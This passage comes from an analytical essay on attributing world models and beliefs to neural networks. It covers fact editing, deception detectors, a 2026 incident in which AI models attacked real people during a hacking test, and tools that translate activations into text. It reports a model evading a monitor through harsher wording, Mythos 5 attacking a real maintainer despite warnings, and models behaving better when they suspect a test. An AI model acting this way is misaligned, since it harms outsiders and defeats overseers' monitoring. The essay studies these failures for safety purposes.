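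*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues more generally that two representations can agree on all observed data but disagree under intervention. Kumar and colleagues could check every pixel of the skull images, so they had the complete behaviour of both networks. No further test of inputs and outputs could have revealed the difference in their representations.

The trained network might still contain neat features along directions that don't line up with single neurons or weights, as Othello-GPT does. To test this, Kumar and colleagues looked for features along the directions in which activations vary most, and also changed many weights at once along random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the bred network still changed in meaningful ways. These tests can't rule out every change of coordinates, but a very complicated one would face the problem that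 Sutter and colleagues identified: the structure could come from the translation rather than the network.

The experiment is better evidence that such a difference is possible than that it is common. It covers only the skull and two other Picbreeder images, and a network that has to draw only one skull gains nothing from learning that skulls are symmetric. Symmetry appeared in the bred network's ancestors long before anything looked like a skull, so later pictures inherited it. In an earlier study, the same evolutionary algorithm produced much larger networks when it was used to copy a given picture, which suggests that the order of discovery matters more than the algorithm. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether training on many skulls would make a network treat the two sides alike.

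Kumar and colleagues also look for signs of fracture in language models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. They consider this clear evidence that the model has separate methods for adding different things. It might also have a single method that received a wrong number when the objects were animals. Intervening on the numbers inside the model could distinguish these explanations. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but it could still have separate methods that all give correct answers.

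### Editing a single fact

Ramsey and colleagues' test of whether Henry can forget one thing has a close counterpart in research on language models, where people try to change a single fact by changing the weights. The mathematics of a simple edit explains one kind of side effect. Suppose that the activations k stand for the Eiffel Tower, and that a weight matrix W turns them into an output Wk that leads to "Paris". We want the output v, which leads to "Rome". The smallest change to the weights that achieves this is

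W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k).

For any other input q, the output changes by

(v − Wk) × (k·q) / (k·k).

If q is at right angles to k, the update doesn't change its output. If q has the same length as k and lies at 120 degrees to it, its output shifts away from Rome by half the difference between Rome and Paris. An input very similar to k, such as one for another Paris landmark, gets most of the push towards Rome. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues made a GPT model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, using a more careful version of this update chosen to reduce such effects on other inputs.

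An edit can also change too little. If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should also place someone standing under the tower in Italy. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences in 2023 and found that edited models often gave the new answer to the original question but didn't change the answers that should follow from it. A model that stored related information in several unconnected places would be expected to behave this way, though the result might also mean that the edit changed only the model's outputs about the Eiffel Tower.

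An edit to a network should change whatever depends on the edited fact, not just one answer, and leave the rest alone. Egan notes that if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can call him. Separability therefore can't require that beliefs change one at a time. Before we can judge an edit, we need a description of what depends on what.

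Finding where a fact is stored may help less than expected in separating a network's parts. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layers that seemed most important for recalling a fact were not reliably the best to edit. If those layers were a separate part that held the fact, editing them should have worked better than editing other layers.

### Beliefs, goals and habits of speech

It may also be impossible to separate a model's information about the world from whatever determines how the model uses it. For example, a robot might store only the product of two numbers. The first is +1 if a door is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The second is +1 if the robot is to approach the door and −1 if it is to avoid it. The robot moves left when the product is +1 and right when it is −1. If a researcher changes the product from +1 to −1, there is no fact about whether the researcher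 has changed a belief about the door or a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone doesn't separate the two, and in this robot, examining the stored number doesn't either.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses an experiment that raises a similar problem. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When they fixed the direction's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge. When asked about its physical form, it said it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the direction causally contributes to what the model does, as a representation of the bridge should. But the edit may have changed what the model represented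 about itself, or it may only have made the model very likely to talk about bridges. Researchers would have to look for other effects of a changed belief to tell which happened.

Kumar and colleagues found a milder example in GPT-4o in April 2025. They asked it to replace certain words in "I am coming for tomorrow that way" and leave the others alone. It replaced "I" with "You" or "We", as instructed, but also changed "am" to "are" or "were". Its tendency to write grammatically seems to have interfered with how it followed the instruction.

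Some networks represent the board of a game separately from its rules. In 2026, Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained a network on two games that differ only in which discs flip. The network used one format for the board in both games and a separate signal for the rules, though it had only those two games to learn.

### Parallel mechanisms

Training can also replace a disorganised solution with a simpler one. Beckmann and Queloz describe grokking, in which a network does well for a long time only on the examples it has memorised, then suddenly begins to solve new ones. Measures of the network's internal complexity usually fall during this change. Researchers have studied grokking mostly in small networks trained on tidy tasks such as modular arithmetic.

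According to Beckmann and Queloz, general mechanisms in large models exist alongside memorised text and crude correlations. They therefore think we should ask which mechanisms a given model uses for a given task, rather than how much language models in general understand.

Parallel mechanisms don't have to be redundant. When Anthropic's researchers examined how a Claude model added 36 and 59, they found one path that estimated the total as roughly 92 and another that computed the last digit, 5, which together give 95. Kumar and colleagues count this as a collection of heuristics rather than a proper algorithm. It isn't the method taught in schools, but "it estimates the size and computes the last digit" is still a short description. It also predicts that disabling the last-digit path would produce answers of about the right size that often end in the wrong digit. For ordinary sums, "it adds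 the two numbers" predicts just as well and is even shorter.

### A matter of degree

Herbert Simon gave a useful way to measure separability in 1962, when he observed that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that the parts of each subsystem affect one another much more strongly than they affect other subsystems. One of his examples was a building whose rooms have thick walls and contain cubicles with thin partitions. Suppose temperature differences between cubicles in the same room shrink at a rate of 1 per minute, and those between rooms at 0.01 per minute. After five minutes, less than 1 percent of a difference within a room remains (e^(−5) ≈ 0.007), but about 95 percent of a difference between rooms does (e^(−0.05) ≈ 0.95). We can then describe each room by a single temperature, although no wall is a perfect insulator.

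A researcher can apply the same idea to a network by editing each supposed part in turn and comparing the effects the description predicts with those it doesn't. In the example with three directions, each edit changes the intended reading by 1 and the other two by 0.5, so the parts are far from separate. With random directions in 512 dimensions, each unintended change is typically only 0.04. But with 1,000 other features, the combined size of those changes is √(1,000/512), or about 1.4, which is larger than the intended change. Whether this matters depends on how many of the features later layers use for the task. So the same representation can be nearly separable for a question about geography but not for one that draws on everything the model has stored.

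The consequences for attributing a world model depend on what one thinks an attribution requires.

| Problem | If a world model must be a basic part | If prediction earns the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Directions overlap | It can survive, if a direction counts as a part | It holds while few features are active |
| One fact is in several unconnected places | No single part is the model | It holds in each context separately |
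| Beliefs and goals share the same states | It fails | It holds for the combination, but not for the belief alone |

Overlap is more of a problem for the stricter view than the table suggests. Someone who counts directions as parts has to specify which directions, and autoencoders of different sizes produce different lists. A defender could wait for a method that finds a unique list, or accept the list that best supports prediction and intervention. The second option removes most of the difference between the stricter view and Dennett's.

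The more permissive view has limits too. Suppose someone says that the trained skull network represents the position of the left eye. The picture doesn't support this, because it would be the same if the network had no such representation. The claim has to predict what happens when we change the network's internals, and so far nobody has found a description shorter than the weights themselves that does. Unless someone finds one, the attribution isn't justified, even though every pixel is right. If a description works for some interventions and fails for others, we can restrict the attribution to the cases in which it works.

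### Inseparability in physics

Physics has two different precedents for accepting inseparable things, and one of them involves no real inseparability. This weakens the objection that inseparability can't count against an attribution because physicists accept it. When two identical pendulums hang side by side, joined by a weak spring, any small motion is a combination of two patterns, one in which they swing together and one in which they swing in opposite directions. Each pattern involves both pendulums equally, but if they start out swinging together, the second pattern never appears. Phonons, the crystal vibrations that Wallace uses as his example of quasiparticles, are patterns of this sort. Ramsey and colleagues were therefore too quick to infer that information involving every part of a network can't consist of separate items.

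Quantum entanglement is a better precedent for things that can't be separated. Two electrons can be in a joint state, the singlet, in which measuring their spins along the same axis always gives opposite results. In standard quantum mechanics, neither electron has a state of its own that accounts for this, so physicists assign a state to the pair. We could treat the robot that stores only a product the same way, attributing to it a disposition to move left without dividing that disposition into a belief and a goal.

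But physicists can write down the singlet state in one line and calculate from it the probabilities for any measurement on either electron. Their description of the whole is short and predicts the results of interventions, so it meets Dennett's criterion. The only description anyone has of the whole trained skull network is the list of its weights. Treating a network as one inseparable system doesn't help us attribute a world model to it unless someone can also give an account, simpler than its list of weights, of how it behaves when we change it.

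## Attributing beliefs to large models in use

Researchers can compare Othello-GPT's internal record with the true board, but nobody can fully describe the world that a commercial language model talks about. People attribute beliefs to these models anyway, and some safety questions depend on these attributions. A model that says something false may be mistaken, acting a part or lying, and we can't tell which without knowing what it believes.

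Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss this problem for tools that try to detect when a model is misleading people, for example by reading its activations. To test such a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that we lack such examples of strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. Labelling an example as strategic deception requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals.

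### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Some deception involves no beliefs about the victim. A stick insect misleads birds by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. It is harder to classify a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play. The dog may understand what its owner will think, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, the second explanation seems more likely.

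Smith and colleagues describe a case with the same ambiguity. A model's training rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It could have planned this or picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but say only further investigation could settle the question.

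Role-play complicates the attribution of beliefs in a different way. In one scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, the prompt tells the model to play a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that the documents were safe, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as a novelist would. MASK would count the answer as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the author of such a prompt probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher, a guess it seldom made about prompts from real products. They acknowledge that asking the question may have prompted the idea.

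A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say anything else under ordinary questioning. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling the model that it could stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, so that its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere.

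Gemini may only have been following instructions. Smith and colleagues doubt this because a prompt to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. But a model that was only following instructions would also respond differently to the two prompts, since an instruction to pretend implies that the pretence can end. A better test would look for consequences that the prompt didn't mention, such as whether Gemini consults Qwen's documentation when it needs information about its own limits.

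### Two unknowns at once

Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's view of belief and treat beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two helps us work out the third. With animals, we can usually assume that their desires concern feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating, and infer their beliefs from their actions. With a language model, we are often unsure of both beliefs and desires. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour fits too many explanations in this situation.

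Nearly all of a chatbot's actions are statements. If a man says that a safe is empty and then tries to break into it, his action shows that he doesn't believe what he said. When a chatbot contradicts itself, there may be no other action to show which belief to attribute to it. Coding agents give investigators more evidence because they also open files and run programs.

Asking the model repeatedly works well if it is sincere, but a model that is keeping up a lie will give the same false answer each time. Researchers can also use the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This gives clear labels when a model writes down a plan to deceive, but a detector that passes a test built from such cases may only be recognising talk of deception. Training a model on documents that present a false claim as true sometimes makes the model believe it, but this can fail, especially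 if the claim is implausible. Checking whether the training worked again requires finding out what the model believes.

### Who is the believer?

When Gemini says that it is Qwen, the belief could belong to the network, to the conversation or to a character. The network's weights are the same in every conversation, so we can describe its belief only conditionally, by saying that it identifies itself as Gemini unless a prompt leads it to do otherwise. Within one conversation, "it believes that it is Qwen" is a short description that predicts many answers. A character's beliefs may be narrower still. If the model plays a secret agent who knows about a breach, the agent and its beliefs disappear when the user ends the story.

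This suggests a way to sort beliefs by experiment. A belief that belongs only to the character disappears when the role-play ends, while one that belongs only to the conversation lasts until a new conversation starts. By this test, the Qwen belief belongs to the conversation, which fits Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation involves a separate agent.

Agents that work on long tasks add another candidate. *Agentic Large Language Models* defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, the program that assembles its prompts, runs its tools and manages its records. When the record of a task grows too long for the model to take in, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. If the summary mentions that a password has expired, the agent may act on this for days, though its weights contain nothing about the password and its activations carry the information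 only while the network is processing the summary.

On Dennett's view, we can treat as the believer whichever candidate gives the best predictions for our purpose. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs attributions that hold across conversations, while a user who wants to know why one chat went wrong doesn't. Representationalists have to settle further questions, such as whether a sentence in a summary can count as one of the agent's internal states.

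### Replaying an incident

A case from 2026 shows how much these attributions can matter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing models' hacking abilities on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in July some models took unsanctioned actions against real people who had no part in the test. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the maintainer of a software project, though it did no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the model's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations.

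Mythos 5 stated during the task that the people it was targeting were simulated. In its first report, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, AISI was uncertain how far the model recognised that they were real.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment just before the attack, without internet access. They condensed the record of the run into the kind of summary that agents continue from, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With each version, they either let Mythos 5 continue the task while a simulator generated the outside world's responses, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

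After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. The additions did not change how often it attacked, and with all 16 it attacked in every run. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The other 22 runs suggest that Mythos 5 was using the summary to decide what to do, so we can't explain the earlier attacks by saying that it ignored the summary altogether.

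Like Mythos 5, other models acted in ways that conflicted with their answers. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

### Rival explanations

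The most charitable explanation is that Mythos 5 mistakenly believed the maintainer was simulated and acted on that belief. This fits what it wrote in July, but the replay makes it unlikely that the attack depended on the belief. The replay works like the test for Clouseau's beliefs. The researchers seem to have removed the belief, and the attack still went ahead. The comparison holds only if the additions changed whatever guided the model's actions as well as its answers.

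Järviniemi and colleagues favour motivated reasoning as the explanation: wanting to finish the task biases the model towards convenient conclusions. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers use such assistants, so the file is no evidence either way. Mythos 5 gave clearly invalid reasons of this kind more often than less capable Anthropic models did, and in all the models tested such reasons always favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also called the maintainer simulated more often as it got further into the task.

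Errors can be one-sided without a motive, though. Mythos 5 knew that it was taking a test, and much of what a model encounters in such tests is simulated. A strong expectation that things are simulated would bias its errors in the same direction as a motive would.

The model may instead have been reckless, knowing that the target might be real and attacking anyway. When Anthropic investigated other incidents involving its models, it found that the models reasoned in a biased way about whether they were on the real internet and were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Or the model may never have considered whether the target was real until someone asked. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

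Two further experiments could separate these explanations. In the first, researchers would make the model state during the task whether the person is real, leave its answer in the record, and let it continue. In the second, they would give it the same evidence in a task that it could finish only if the person were real, so that "real" becomes the convenient answer. The explanations predict different results:

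| Explanation | Answer during the task | What it does next | Answer when the task needs a real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Simulated | Attacks | Simulated |
| Motivated reasoning | Simulated | Attacks | Real |
| It hadn't considered the question | Real | Stops | Real |
| Recklessness | Real | Attacks | Real |

More than one explanation could be right, since the same model may behave differently from run to run. Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest that training in good behaviour carries over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. This would explain how the gap between answers and actions arose, but it fits either of the last two rows.

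A problem with any such experiment is that models may recognise it as a test of their conduct. In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Its reasoning mentioned in only 2 percent of runs that the scenario might be a test of alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended. Later Anthropic models attacked rarely or never, but mentioned that possibility much more often. Their better behaviour may come from better values or from a belief that they are being tested.

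Changing a model's activations can help to separate these two attributions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 percent of cases on the company's existing alignment tests. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8 percent. This is good evidence that recognising tests had improved the model's behaviour, provided that subtracting an unrelated direction of the same size doesn't have a similar effect.

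### Translating activations into text

Investigators often learn what a model is thinking from its chain of thought, which is becoming less dependable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning can also mislead. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident because the model's invalid reasoning appeared to justify it.

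These concerns are partly why Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. The team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how networks work, by splitting them into understandable components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that over the previous year the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring models by inspecting their activations. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had announced a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

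Both teams now judge their tools more by how useful they are, as Dennett would recommend, and less by whether they reveal a network's basic parts. Because this is a decision about how to spend limited time, it is only weak evidence against a clean decomposition, which might exist but be too hard to find soon.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how to translate activations into text. They start with two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations x and writes a description in ordinary language. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this description and produces a new list x̂. They use reinforcement learning to train both copies together so that x̂ comes as close as possible to x. Leaving something important about x out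 of the description makes x harder to reconstruct.

This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so they need separate checks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models they studied. For instance, the descriptions revealed a user's occupation when the context gave clues to it. In an auditing test, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with a translator did better than those using the baseline methods.

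Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to identify cases in which, as they put it, the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. They supported these findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt.

### Reading a belief or constructing one

Accurate reconstruction shows that a description carries information about the activations, but not that each statement in it is true. Suppose a verbalizer outputs "The user is a nurse, lives in Leeds and is worried about a patient." If removing "lives in Leeds" doesn't make the reconstruction worse, that detail may be made up. Even a phrase that improves the reconstruction may not have its ordinary meaning, because the verbalizer and reconstructor are trained together and could come to use "worried" for any question about medicine. Rewording the description would help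 detect this, since "anxious" should work about as well as "worried" if the reconstructor relies on the ordinary meaning.

The verbalizer might also draw conclusions that the original model never drew, a worry already familiar from powerful probes. For example, the original model's activations could record that a story involves an invented company and a suspiciously convenient secret. A verbalizer that is itself a capable language model could infer from this that the story is a test and report that inference as the original model's belief, even though the original model had not used the information in this way.

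Researchers could distinguish the two cases by using the reconstructor to intervene on the model. They could change "this is a test" to "this is a real request" in a description, compute how the reconstructed activations change, and apply the same change to the original model's activations. If the model then behaves as it does with requests it takes to be real, the description has identified something that guides its behaviour. If its behaviour doesn't change, the model may still contain the information, but the claim that it believes it is being tested loses its main support.

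A translator that passes this test will still invent some of what it writes. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at the office and says they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the flat. The translator has to choose some words, so its sentence may be more specific than the state it describes. One remedy is to generate many descriptions of the same activations and trust only what they have in common.

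Agreement between descriptions would be less reassuring in a case like Mythos 5's. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the model might inherit its tendency to conclude that people are simulated, and every description could then repeat that mistake. A verbalizer built from a different model would be a useful check, especially if it had shown no such bias on cases where researchers already knew the answer.
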